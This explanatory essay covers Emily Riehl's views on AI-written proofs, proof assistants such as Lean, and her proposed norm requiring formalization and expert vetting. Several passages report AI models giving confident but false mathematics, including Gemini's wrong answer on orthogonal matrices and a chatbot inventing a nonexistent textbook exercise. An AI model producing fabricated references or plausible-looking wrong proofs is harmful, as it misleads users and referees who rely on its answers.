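# Emily Riehl on AI-generated proofs and mathematical understanding

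## Who Emily Riehl is and how computers check proofs

Emily Riehl is a professor of mathematics at Johns Hopkins University. Her main field is category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them, and in particular its infinite-dimensional extension, ∞-category theory. She won a research prize from the Association for Women in Mathematics partly for her work on the subject, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Emily Riehl Conducts the Mathematical Orchestra From the Middle* (2020), and she and Dominic Verity published a book on it, *Elements of ∞-Category Theory*, in 2022. She also works in homotopy type theory, a newer logical foundation for mathematics that treats a proof that two things are equal as something like a path between them. She came to this field late. In the slides of a recent talk, *Thoughts on the future of type theory in mathematics* (2026), she recalls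 that she could not have stated the axioms of set theory when she earned her PhD, and that certain proofs in type theory became clear to her only once she taught a course on it, with problem sets in the proof-checking program Agda. She also edits a journal in a subfield whose papers tend to be long and hard to referee, and as an editor, she says she is "extremely concerned" about AI-generated proofs.

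Riehl entered the press debate on AI and mathematics in July 2023, when The New York Times published Siobhan Roberts's *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (2023). According to Riehl's *Media* page, the article briefly describes her experience with computer-checked proofs. She developed her position on AI in talks in 2025. At the Simons Institute in April, in *Testing Artificial Mathematical Intelligence*, she proposed a norm under which AI-generated text would count as a proof only with a computer-checked version and expert vetting. She repeated the proposal in May in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*. In August, Scientific American published her essay *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025). In September, she gave a longer version of the May talk, without the norm, at a workshop in Leiden.

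That November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, posted her slide to a forum for users of the proof-checking program Lean, in a thread archived as *Discussion* (2025). Riehl replied that the norm was a preliminary proposal, meant to provoke, and that she was happy to defend it. She argued for the norm on American radio on 27 March 2026, in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?* (2026), and again in May at TYPES (2026), a conference on type theory in Gothenburg. By then its wording had not changed in thirteen months.

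### What a proof assistant checks

Most proofs are natural-language proofs, written in the mix of prose and symbols found in mathematics journals. The author leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof includes every step. Its author writes it in a precise computer language, and a program called a proof assistant checks it. Proof assistants are conventional software built by human experts and contain no AI. In her essay for Scientific American, Riehl imagines a letter from a stranger that purports to prove a theorem. If the proof is in prose, she has to study every line before she knows whether to believe it. If it is in a formal language, the proof assistant checks the logic, and she only has to understand the technical terms in the statement of the theorem.

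Lean is the proof assistant mathematicians use most. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of formalized mathematics, so that a new proof can cite old ones instead of starting from the axioms.

The checking relies on an idea from type theory. A type is a kind of thing, such as "natural number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and every expression in the language has one. In Lean and similar systems, a mathematical statement is also a type, and its elements are the proofs of that statement. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A contradiction is a type with no elements. The computer checks a proof by confirming that the expression has the type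 its author claims, much as a compiler rejects a program that adds a number to a word.

In the Leiden slides, Riehl demonstrates this with Cantor's theorem that no function *f* from the natural numbers to sets of natural numbers reaches every such set. As a type, the theorem takes any *f* and a proof *h* that *f* reaches every set, and yields a contradiction. So the user begins by assuming *f* and *h*. She defines *D* as the set of numbers *k* that do not belong to *f(k)*, and the program confirms that *D* is a set of natural numbers. She applies *h* to *D*, and the program confirms that this supplies a number *d* with *f(d) = D*. It follows that *d* belongs to *D* exactly when it does not. The program requires a proof of each direction of this last claim and rejects the argument if the user gives only one.

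The elaborator translates what the user types into the underlying logic, and the kernel, a small trusted core, checks the result against the logical rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or a language model submitted the proof.

Her worked example in Lean is humbler than Cantor's theorem: the symmetric matrices form a subspace. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and it is symmetric if the entry in row *i* and column *j* always equals the entry in row *j* and column *i*, in symbols Aᵢⱼ = Aⱼᵢ. A subspace is a collection that contains the zero matrix and that one cannot leave by adding two members or by multiplying a member by a number. Once Riehl declares that she is defining a subspace, Lean generates the list of things she owes, each marked with the placeholder "sorry". She fills in the first, the "carrier", by specifying that the members are the symmetric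 matrices. A side panel then displays what remains to be shown, and she reduces it in stages:

1. The goal is that if A and B are symmetric, so is A + B.
2. She assumes that A and B are symmetric and takes arbitrary indices *i* and *j*. The goal becomes (A + B)ᵢⱼ = (A + B)ⱼᵢ.
3. She unfolds the definition of matrix addition, which works entry by entry. The goal becomes Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ = Aⱼᵢ + Bⱼᵢ.
4. By assumption Aᵢⱼ = Aⱼᵢ and Bᵢⱼ = Bⱼᵢ. She substitutes, the two sides agree, and the panel reads "no goals".

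The remaining checks, for the zero matrix and multiplication by a number, work the same way. A textbook would cover the whole proof in one sentence, or with the word "clearly".

Riehl warns that Lean cannot check whether the definitions and the theorem statement express what the author meant. If she had typed the condition for diagonal matrices, those with zeros everywhere off the main diagonal, into the carrier, Lean would still have accepted a suitable proof, because diagonal matrices also form a subspace. She would have proved a true theorem, but not the one she announced. In this example, anyone can catch the mistake by reading one line. In research mathematics, a single term in the statement may depend on a long chain of other definitions, and somebody has to read those too.

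The forum thread in *Discussion* describes a project by Eric Vergo, a former engineer who calls himself "barely a mathematician". He spent about 100 hours prompting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to produce more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials. All of the code passed the checker. Vergo did not think the main statement was wrong, but he could not vouch for it because the code used objects he had never encountered. As a partial remedy, Kim Morrison, who has contributed much of Mathlib's category theory, proposed that such projects put the main statement in a separate file that draws only on Mathlib, so that a reviewer knows exactly which lines a person needs to check. This leaves less to read, but someone competent still has to read it.

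### What formalization cost by hand

Riehl knows from her own work how much effort a formal proof takes. In less than one page of their book, she and Verity show how ordinary categories sit inside ∞-categories. Formalizing that page in Lean took her and Mario Carneiro, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology, three months of part-time work. Review by Mathlib's maintainers took another six months. The code came to 2,240 lines in seven submissions, and she and Carneiro then wrote a 19-page paper to explain it.

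Carneiro and Riehl's *Formalizing colimits in Cat* (2025) describes some of the work involved. In an informal proof, the result follows from a general theorem that Mathlib already had. But the theorem applies only if the category of all categories has "colimits", which roughly means that gluing categories together along any pattern gives another category. Neither Mathlib nor the libraries of the other major proof assistants had a proof of this.

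Gluing objects together can create new arrows. If there is one arrow from one object to another, gluing the two objects together makes that arrow begin and end at the same place. One can then follow it any number of times, so the result has one object and a separate arrow for every natural number. Carneiro and Riehl ended up reversing the usual order. They proved the result about the embedding directly and got the colimits from it as a corollary. The final proof of their first main theorem is one line of Lean, and nearly all the work is in the definitions and lemmas it cites.

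Riehl sums up the added work as a 19-fold expansion, from one page to nineteen. This measure is rough, since it compares a proof with an article about formalizing it, and part of the work filled a gap in the library that nobody will have to fill again. The time taken is perhaps more informative. Review took about twice as long as writing (five and a half months according to the paper, six according to the slides), even though a machine could check the code's logic. Presumably much of that time went on things a machine cannot check, such as whether the definitions would be useful to later users.

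Riehl uses the term "invisible mathematics" for whatever a pen-and-paper proof leaves out and a formal proof must include, which accounts for the gap between the one page and the 2,240 lines. Some of it is bookkeeping. A formal library has to give every collection a size label, called a "universe level", to avoid the paradoxes of sets that contain themselves, and the category of categories needs two such labels that a textbook would never mention. Some of it comes from the habit of treating different things as the same, such as using a whole number where a real number belongs. Her list also includes design choices, equivalent definitions of one concept, and whole theories that experts take for granted. An author can leave all this out without error because the intended reader already knows it, but someone has to type it in for a computer.

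For ∞-categories, the invisible part could overwhelm the rest. An ∞-category has objects, arrows between them, "higher homotopies" between the arrows, further homotopies between those, and so on without end. Built out of sets, as it would be in Mathlib, an ∞-category is an infinite family of collections with maps among them, and a construction has to respect every level. Riehl gets around this by changing the foundation. In a synthetic theory, the rules of the language are about ∞-categories from the start, as Euclid's axioms are about points and lines, so one doesn't have to build ∞-categories out of something simpler. Riehl and Michael Shulman devised such a theory, and Nikolai Kudasov's experimental proof assistant Rzk implements a version of it.

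The first large test was the Yoneda lemma, often called the fundamental theorem of category theory, which states roughly that an object is determined by its relationships to all other objects. Kudasov, Riehl and Weinberger (2023), in *Formalizing the ∞-Categorical Yoneda Lemma*, gave the first formal proof of the ∞-categorical version. The lemma matches the arrows from *a* to *b* with the "natural" rules for turning every arrow into *a* into an arrow into *b*, where natural means compatible with composition. An arrow from *a* to *b* gives such a rule by composing it with each arrow into *a*. Conversely, applying a rule to the identity arrow on *a* gives an arrow from *a* to *b*. The remaining step is to show that each procedure undoes the other, and half of that step requires the rule to be natural. In a set-based treatment, proving naturality for ∞-categories means verifying infinitely many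 conditions. In Rzk it is automatic, because every rule of this kind that the language can express is natural.

In May 2026 Riehl still considered the ∞-categorical Yoneda lemma out of scope in Lean for the foreseeable future. Rzk has meanwhile gained a modest following. *Rzk* (2026) lists a master's thesis formalized in it, a summer school that taught it and a game for learners that is still in progress. The drawback is that theorems formalized in Rzk are not part of Mathlib, and Riehl considers how to make such libraries communicate an unsolved question.

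### Letting machines do the formalizing

At months of work per page, formal proof would be out of reach for most mathematicians, so Riehl is interested in autoformalization, the use of AI to write definitions, theorems and proofs in a form that a proof assistant can check. In *Can machines think logically?*, Riehl traces its early steps. In 2022, researchers from Google, Stanford and Cambridge found that language models did reasonably well at translating theorem statements into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. A year later, a system called Baldur generated and repaired whole proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which combined a language model with a program that makes logical deductions, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad within the competition's time limit.

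DeepMind's AlphaProof followed the same year and matched the silver medallists at the 2024 olympiad, one point short of gold, as Krywko reported in *DeepMind’s latest* (2025). In her April 2025 slides, Riehl proposes a series of tests for mathematical AI. One uses contest problems, with the further challenge of translating them from ordinary language into formal language. She observes in a footnote that humans did this step in recent tests of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry. The remark is apt because the translation of the statement is the part that a proof assistant cannot check. She also proposes separate tests for formalizing statements, definitions and proofs, and for each she wants the library's maintainers to judge the result alongside the program.

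The start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, though Riehl noted in Scientific American that the questions still had to be written to suit the models. In the spring of 2026, while revising her textbook *Category Theory in Context*, she wanted a particular counterexample. A chatbot's search of the literature gave her what she called "a lot of nonsense", including a reference to an exercise in her own book that does not exist. Riehl then worked out counterexamples herself and had Harmonic's autoformalization agent, Aristotle, check them in Lean.

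## Why Riehl wants AI-written proofs formally verified

Riehl had been saying for over a year that a language model's mathematics looks right whether or not it is right. Her most recent example is her failed search, in the spring of 2026, for a counterexample involving Kan extensions. A Kan extension is the best available way to extend a functor, a map between categories, from a smaller category to a larger one. If the larger category contains a full copy of the smaller one, extending a functor and then restricting it should ideally give back the original. This holds for "pointwise" Kan extensions, which can be computed object by object, and Riehl wanted a non-pointwise Kan extension for which it fails. ChatGPT 5.2 proposed constructions that were not Kan extensions, and it produced what Riehl calls an "honest admission" only after she had pointed out the errors.

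Her earliest example is far more elementary. By early 2025 Riehl was showing audiences an answer that Google's Gemini had given to one of her linear algebra students, who was working on a practice exam. The student had asked whether the orthogonal matrices form a subspace of the square matrices. A matrix A is orthogonal if its transpose, the matrix with rows and columns swapped, is its inverse. In symbols, AᵀA = I, where I is the identity matrix. Gemini defined both terms correctly and then answered yes, on three grounds:

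- The sum of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. This is false: I is orthogonal, but I + I = 2I, and (2I)ᵀ(2I) is 4I rather than I.
- Any multiple of an orthogonal matrix is orthogonal. The same matrix refutes this, since 2I is a multiple of I.
- The zero matrix is orthogonal. It has no inverse, so it cannot be.

In Lean this answer would have got nowhere, because the goals that Riehl closed for symmetric matrices have no proof for orthogonal ones.

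In her August 2025 essay for Scientific American, Riehl describes "vibe proving", the habit of relying on a model's answers, as chatting about mathematics with the model as one would with a colleague, using questions that begin "Is it true that...". In her experience, the replies were usually correct on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". Every model she had asked wrongly assumed that the ordinary theory of idempotents carries over unchanged to ∞-categories. An idempotent is an arrow that has the same effect applied twice as it does applied once. In an ordinary category, this is a single equation, *e∘e = e*. In an ∞-category, a homotopy replaces the equation, and a well-behaved idempotent needs further homotopies above that one. A specialist notices the mistake at once, but other readers can't tell the faulty step from the rest of the argument.

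These examples are poor evidence of what models can do now. Goldberg (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, reports in *Mathematics and AI* that since the end of July 2026 single prompts have solved some difficult research problems, including ones she had tried and failed to solve. But Riehl's argument doesn't depend on models being bad at mathematics. In her slides, she concedes that much of their mathematics is "pretty good", and adds that "pretty good is not good enough", because one minor error can make a false conclusion appear proven. If anything, a rare error in a long and otherwise sound proof is harder to find than Gemini's three in a row. As models improve, though, AI proofs may no longer go wrong more often than human ones, in which case they may not need a separate rule.

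### Why human proofs get more trust

In her talks, Riehl cites cases in which human-written proofs were not fully checked. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. After four years, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then set out to verify it with proof assistants, a project that took eleven years. Riehl also cites two Fields Medalists who turned to formalization. Vladimir Voevodsky found mistakes in his own well-studied papers and concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail". Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his proofs and noticed that, as far as he knew, every study group on the theory had stopped before reaching it.

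A formal proof also doesn't guarantee a quick review. Riehl says that in September 2024 she and her co-authors submitted an 87-page paper with a library of proofs checked in Agda. A year later, it was still waiting for a referee's report.

Yet mathematics has largely avoided the replication crisis, in which researchers in other fields could not reproduce many published findings. Riehl gives two reasons. Any reader can work through a proof independently, so a paper's mistakes are eventually corrected if enough people read it. Mathematicians are also careful about claiming to have a proof. She made the second point most directly in a March 2026 radio conversation, Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), where she said the profession has a strong norm that you do not post a proof unless you believe it. A language model has no beliefs, so nobody can hold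 it to that norm, and "we should demand more of a proof written by an AI". She added that she has no real theory of mind for language models and that such metaphors are imperfect.

In the forum thread that Buzzard started in November 2025, Riehl gave a further reason. A human proof has more evidence behind it than appears on the page, so someone can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. Some recent figures fit this. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, reports a search for counterexamples to the claims in 656 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv before August 2026. About 30 percent had an error with a simple repair, and about 6 percent had one that required reworking a central claim. Among 137 papers from August and September, the shares fell to 16 percent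 and 1.5 percent. The 1.5 percent is two papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Gehrunger also reports that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting. If that explains the improvement, part of the reliability that Riehl credits to careful authors now comes from AI.

The trust argument has a gap, because a person still decides to post the AI's text. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who appeared alongside Riehl on Science Friday, had counted the papers posted in September 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem with a million-dollar prize. There were about 12, and as far as he could tell, 11 were AI-generated nonsense. The people who posted them may well have believed them, but they lacked the training to judge, and the usual norm depends on that training. Matteo Capucci, a category theorist, made a similar point in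 a discussion archived as *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math* (Blanchard, 2025). Readers trust a mathematician partly because they trust the people who trained her and because she stakes her reputation on the result. A model has neither safeguard, and it writes too fast for people to check everything by hand.

Riehl imagines a letter from a stranger in Erode, the city in southern India where Srinivasa Ramanujan was born. In 1913 Ramanujan, then unknown, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy with his ideas, and his career depended on Hardy taking the time to decipher them. A formal proof would have spared Hardy much of that work, which is why she thinks proof assistants could help democratize mathematics. Like the stranger, an AI model has no reputation for readers to rely on, but it can produce thousands of purported proofs a day.

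### The rule and what kind of rule it is

Riehl's proposed norm applies to original mathematics produced by an AI system. Such text "will not be considered as a proof unless" it meets two conditions:

1. Its author presents it both in natural language and as "a computer formalization of all definitions, theorems, and proofs".
2. The proof assistant has accepted the formalization, and human expert referees "have vetted both the formalization and the paired text".

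Under the rule, neither convincing prose nor thoroughly checked code is enough on its own to count as a proof. Cutts (2026) reported in *AI is turning math into a science* that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in November 2026 without a traditional written proof. It would therefore not yet count, even though the code establishes that the theorem is true.

Riehl meant the proposal to provoke, but she also told the forum that it is "deliberately a higher standard" than the one for human proofs. In her slides she accepts that this standard will slow progress in the near term and delay the day when mathematicians recognize a machine as mathematically intelligent. She expects the gain in reliability to be worth it.

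Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, responded to the version of the norm that Riehl gave in May 2025. In *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, he argues that the norm is a policy position, not an analysis of what the word "proof" means. He thinks this is the more interesting project. The notion of proof has changed before and will probably change again, so it makes sense to ask which arguments mathematicians ought to accept. Riehl's framing supports this reading. In her Bristol lecture, *A conversation on professional norms in mathematics*, she presented the norm after sections on classroom agreements, labour unions and universities' response to climate change, all matters that a profession can decide.

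Clarke-Doane is less convinced by Riehl's explanation of why mathematicians agree so much. When they all accept that there are infinitely many primes, they might be agreeing that this is so, that it follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic, or only that it follows from those axioms in classical logic. Even the last and most modest claim can depend on the logic used to check it. Philosophers dispute which logic is correct, so the care taken by authors and referees cannot explain agreement at that level. A proof assistant does not settle the dispute, though its rules are explicit. The dispute matters little for a policy on AI papers, which should be judged by whether it would do more good than harm. Most of the forum's objections are about that.

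### Who counts as an AI author, and who would admit it

Timothy Chow, a mathematician in the thread, objected that human and AI work can't be cleanly separated. Mathematicians have used computers in proofs for decades. Doron Zeilberger lists his computer, which generates mathematical text, as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. Chow had also sat on a prize committee that considered a proof relying on a notebook in Mathematica, a commercial program whose source code users cannot inspect. He had to email an author for a missing component before he could run the notebook. The committee awarded the prize despite misgivings, and Chow asked whether Riehl's rule would have required them to say the work was not a proof. She replied that she had little experience with proofs of this kind and would rather hear from people like him about how to vet them.

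AI has since made the line harder to draw. In *Where will all the papers go?*, Craven (2026) imagines a mathematician who asks a model whether the outline of her proof looks right and whether anyone has already proved one of her lemmas. The model finds a 1990s paper containing a very similar result with an easily adapted proof, finds a counterexample to one of her steps, and speeds up her code. Craven counts every line of the proof as human, but the mathematician finished it in half the time. Jason Rute, another participant in the thread, raised the case of an author who fully understands a proof that an AI found. Riehl answered that much depends on how long the argument is and how easy it looks in retrospect. She said everyone might be happy with a natural-language proof of a simple lemma, but wondered why one wouldn't just formalize it. Her answer is sensible, but it replaces a yes-or-no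 rule with a judgement about difficulty, and the wording of the norm contains no such exception.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Riehl's, arguing that correctness should be judged by one standard whether or not the author used AI, and that authors should disclose what the tools did. Chow began from much the same position, arguing that the origin of a properly vetted argument shouldn't matter. He later saw some use in a double standard, reasoning that most mathematicians see little value in proof assistants but detest AI-generated proofs, and that this dislike might win support for proof assistants.

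Chow remained worried about honesty. Rute had pointed out that in many areas a Lean proof is hard to produce, and that formalizing the background is harder still. Chow cited two mathematicians who struggled for days to prove in Lean a fact that an ordinary combinatorics paper would leave unproved. If admitting to AI use means months of work with a proof assistant and lying takes no effort, he argued, most people will lie. Rute had already met a doctoral student who got a key idea for his thesis from a language model and didn't want to admit it. Terence Tao, the UCLA mathematician, added that if many researchers use AI in secret, they will find it harder to condemn bad AI mathematics from amateurs.

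In the thread, Riehl did not answer the point about lying, but formalization has become much easier since then. The prompts Goldberg describes ask for a solution, a Lean certificate and a written paper together. An honest author loses very little by complying when this works, but when it doesn't, the incentive Chow described remains, and an editor still has no reliable way to tell who used AI.

### Fields that Lean cannot reach, and code that nobody reads

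The norm requires a formalization of *all* definitions, theorems and proofs, which is not yet possible in some fields. Riehl listed this problem among her open questions in May 2026. It affects her own subject, where even the Yoneda lemma could not be formalized in Lean. Read strictly, the norm would exclude a correct AI proof if the formal library lacked a definition the proof needed.

Tao suggested a hybrid in which an author formalizes only the most intricate part of the argument. The author states the lemmas it depends on as axioms in Lean, then formalizes the steps from those lemmas to the conclusion. Lean certifies that the conclusion follows if the lemmas hold. The lemmas themselves rest on published papers or ordinary proofs, and human readers remain responsible for checking them. If a lemma is false, or the author has copied it wrongly from the literature, Lean's check does not establish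 the final theorem. Mathematicians already work this way when they use computer algebra software to evaluate an integral in the middle of a handwritten proof.

Riehl agreed that a hybrid approach "makes sense in a lot of scenarios", and she would extend it to human authors. As mathematical writing gets easier to produce, she wants authors to take back some of the work they now leave to readers. They would formalize their most delicate arguments and use the prose to explain the larger ideas. The hybrid approach is more workable than the rule as she words it, but weaker, because it drops the word "all". Her slides from May 2026 still have the strict version.

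The remaining objection is the volume of formalized work that AI could produce. Eric Vergo, the former engineer who spent 100 hours having Claude Code write Lean he could not judge, had expected Lean to be inherently protected from low-quality AI work but grew less sure as he went. He asked whether its community could handle 10 such submissions a day, or 1,000. He supports Riehl's norm but warned that it could worsen the problem by sending more AI-generated code to Mathlib's volunteer reviewers. *Vibe Formalisation and Slop Mathematics* (Tanswell, 2026) describes people using language models to put crank mathematics into Lean. John Baez, a mathematical physicist in the category theorists' discussion, predicted that if universities and journals begin to reward formal proofs, people will generate large numbers of rigorous proofs of boring results.

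Kim Morrison's separate file for the main statement was half of a test that a program could run. A second file would contain only the claim that this statement has a proof, and could draw on the rest of the project. A project that failed the test would not count. The test works only when Mathlib already has all the definitions the statement needs. If any were missing, Morrison wanted a person to get them into Mathlib first.

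On Science Friday, Riehl said that proof assistants can help weed out AI slop. They can clearly help weed out false proofs, but they do nothing to reduce the number of true ones. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution". Nearly fifty years ago, these two computer scientists and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem only as they read, criticize and use it. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that human attention cannot keep up with machine output.

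Riehl accepts much of this in the second half of her norm, which makes expert readers indispensable but does not specify where they will come from. In the Bristol lecture she quoted the mathematician Izabella Łaba, who complains that academics spend "an astounding amount of time and energy on gatekeeping", including refereeing, and would like to halve it. Riehl's rule would add to this work, because someone would have to vet the code as well as the prose of every AI proof. It would probably create a long queue of results that are formally correct but do not yet count as proofs under the rule, though they would at least be labelled honestly. In May 2026 Riehl herself asked whether anyone will want to read AI-generated formal proofs, and whether they sometimes do more harm than good.

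### Software and AI safety

Riehl thinks the same method could be useful outside mathematics, though she has said little about it. Her Scientific American essay mentions in passing that proof assistants could "even improve AI safety". Engineers already use proof assistants to show that a program meets a specification, a precise description of what it should do. In a June 2025 *Colloquium* talk at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Riehl proposed that a generative model write the program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and that a proof assistant check the proof before anyone uses the program. She expects people to develop the languages for specifying what programs should do and AI to speed up the rest. She cites as a precedent researchers in Australia who used formally verified software to make autonomous aircraft highly robust against cyberattacks.

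The idea suits flight control better than chatbots, because engineers can specify much of what an aircraft's software must never do, while nobody has a comparable specification for giving honest advice. Even for an aircraft, the proof covers only what is in the specification, so someone has to read the specification as carefully as a referee reads the statement of a theorem.

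## What Riehl thinks a correct proof can still lack

A proof can pass every check in Lean and still add very little to human understanding of mathematics. An airline passenger doesn't need to understand the proof that the flight software works, but mathematicians want to know why a proof goes through. Riehl ends her May 2025 slides by asking how routine formalization would affect human understanding of mathematics, which she calls "the real point of what we do".

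### Thurston and the four-color theorem

Riehl takes this view from William Thurston, a topologist and Fields Medalist, who set it out in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1994 reply to an article about speculation in mathematics. Thurston describes a popular picture of the subject in which mathematicians start from axioms and look for a chain of deductions that settles a precise question. He objects that this leaves out where the questions come from. He also says that mathematicians succeed when people can think more clearly about mathematics than before, and that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

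Thurston's main illustration is the derivative, which can be understood as the slope of a tangent line, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or as what the curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. A student has to absorb each of these separately and reconcile it with the others. Thurston warns that the differences start to disappear once someone translates the ideas into formal definitions. He also says that two specialists can often convey a proof to each other in minutes, with gestures and sketches, while the same proof takes an hour in a lecture and 15 or 20 pages in a journal. Formalization in Lean can lengthen a proof further, as it did for Riehl, who needed 2,240 lines for one page of her book.

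The example Riehl quotes from the essay is the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, and a computer worked on them for over a month, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). The proof included 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. Many mathematicians were unhappy with it. Thurston thought this had little to do with doubts about correctness and came from a "continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Haken as saying of the theorem that he "could perfectly live without knowing this". He thought the problem mattered because it forced mathematicians to develop new methods.

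A formal check would not have answered Thurston's complaint. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that however you divide the whole numbers into two groups, at least one group contains a solution of a² + b² = c². Their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, and although a program has verified it, nobody has read it.

Riehl acknowledges a tension between her interest in formal proof and her interest in understanding. In her slides, she writes that the demands of formalization run counter to an old blog post by Tao, "There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs". In a passage that *Intuition and Mathematics* also quotes, Tao warns that students who learn to be rigorous often discard their intuition and get stuck at a formal level. He thinks rigor should destroy bad intuition and refine good intuition.

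Her own experience with proof assistants partly reconciles the two. She finds their pedantry "both deeply frustrating and unexpectedly seductive", because the program rejects anything vague, which makes her concentrate. She also gets confirmation several times a day that she has got something right, which hardly ever happens in ordinary research. In her 2026 slides, Riehl credits type theory with making her a better mathematician. But these benefits go to the person who does the formalizing, so an author who has an AI agent write the Lean code misses them, even though the proof is still certified.

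### Proofs from an oracle

In March 2026, Science Friday played Riehl a clip in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz predicted that computers would soon produce correct mathematics that nobody could understand. The computers would be like oracles, he said, and people would be "sitting there with our mouth open". Riehl agreed that an oracle that only sorted true theorems from false ones would be unsatisfactory. When a proof fails to explain why its conclusion holds, she said, mathematicians look for one that does, and they celebrate people who reprove old theorems almost as much as people who prove new ones. She expected them to treat an opaque AI proof the same way. In her view, an AI that delivers a large, hard-to-understand proof "has not finished its job" and should also supply an explanation.

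Riehl then suggested that the explanation should perhaps also be formal, so that software could start checking it. This would help with verification, but it is an odd way to make a proof easier to understand if, as Thurston argues, ways of thinking get lost in formal language.

Daniel Litt, the other guest, wasn't convinced that the oracle would be opaque. He asked why an AI tool that can prove an awesome theorem wouldn't also be able to explain it really well. In 2025 he had told Quanta Magazine, for its article *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*, that he would "very happily" learn a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a language model that could explain it. He and Riehl want the same thing from a proof but disagree about how likely a machine is to provide it.

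So far the evidence is mixed. Some AI proofs are easy to follow. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon told Scientific American that OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about covering every edge of a network exactly twice with loops, is surprisingly short. But the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, is very hard to follow. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof was supposed to achieve, it pieced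 together a reasonable answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

This partly supports Litt. A model could explain the proof, but only once an expert knew what to ask, and the published text didn't explain it. Aaronson wrote that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release yet, but he was writing one day after it came out.

Riehl's prediction about what mathematicians would do next looks accurate. In her first messages, Moshkovitz already suggested that there may be another proof, using a code she considers "natural". After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, Will Sawin of Princeton interpreted the result and pursued a follow-up question, he told Lee in *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*.

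Aaronson gives a practical reason why human understanding matters even if models can use the results without it. Mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, some of them useful. He concedes that this won't persuade anyone who is happy to let AI models do the understanding and applying too. Riehl's position doesn't depend on usefulness. If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, a model that understands on our behalf has not achieved that purpose. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) takes the same position, calling theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product.

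### What the search for a proof leaves behind

In the forum thread that Buzzard started, Tao argued that much of the understanding comes from the search for a proof. Researchers try different strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from the failures. Most of this benefits only them, as skill and experience, but some of it reaches readers through small decisions, such as the order in which a paper introduces its parts or a change from the usual notation. A machine-generated proof can pass every test and still lack this "penumbra of additional insight". Tao took Riehl's norm as an attempt to keep both the proofs and the insight in the literature.

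Joseph Myers, another participant, applied the point to formal libraries. People who build up a theory in Mathlib learn which definitions are convenient, and when many proofs turn out awkward, they may realize that a definition was badly chosen. An AI could write a thousand proofs from that definition, and tidy up each one, without ever pointing out the problem.

Eric Vergo disagreed with Tao about the record machines leave of their work. He argued that an AI agent working with Lean produces drafts, error messages and changes of strategy as text that people or other models can search for insights, whereas humans forget things and erase their chalkboards. Tao partly agreed, saying that in his work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error, the intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow was more doubtful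 because a paper that recorded every failed attempt would be harder to read.

Vergo's idea also requires someone to publish the logs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's October release and found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used and a compressed summary of the model's attempts, while the rest came with neither. For nearly all the other results, readers have the finished text and must work out for themselves how anyone might have thought of it.

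Chow also doubted that Tao had identified the norm's main purpose. He had listened to Riehl's entire talk, and she seemed to him mostly worried that plausible but false mathematics would overwhelm referees. Riehl's replies partly support both of them. She wrote that she had set a higher standard for AI "for the reason that Terence Tao describes", and a few minutes later she called the norm a defense against vibe proving. The norm's wording fits Chow's reading better, since it requires expert referees to vet the code and the prose, but a correct proof that explained nothing could satisfy them. Her radio remark about the unfinished job goes further than the norm.

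### Correct proofs of unimportant theorems

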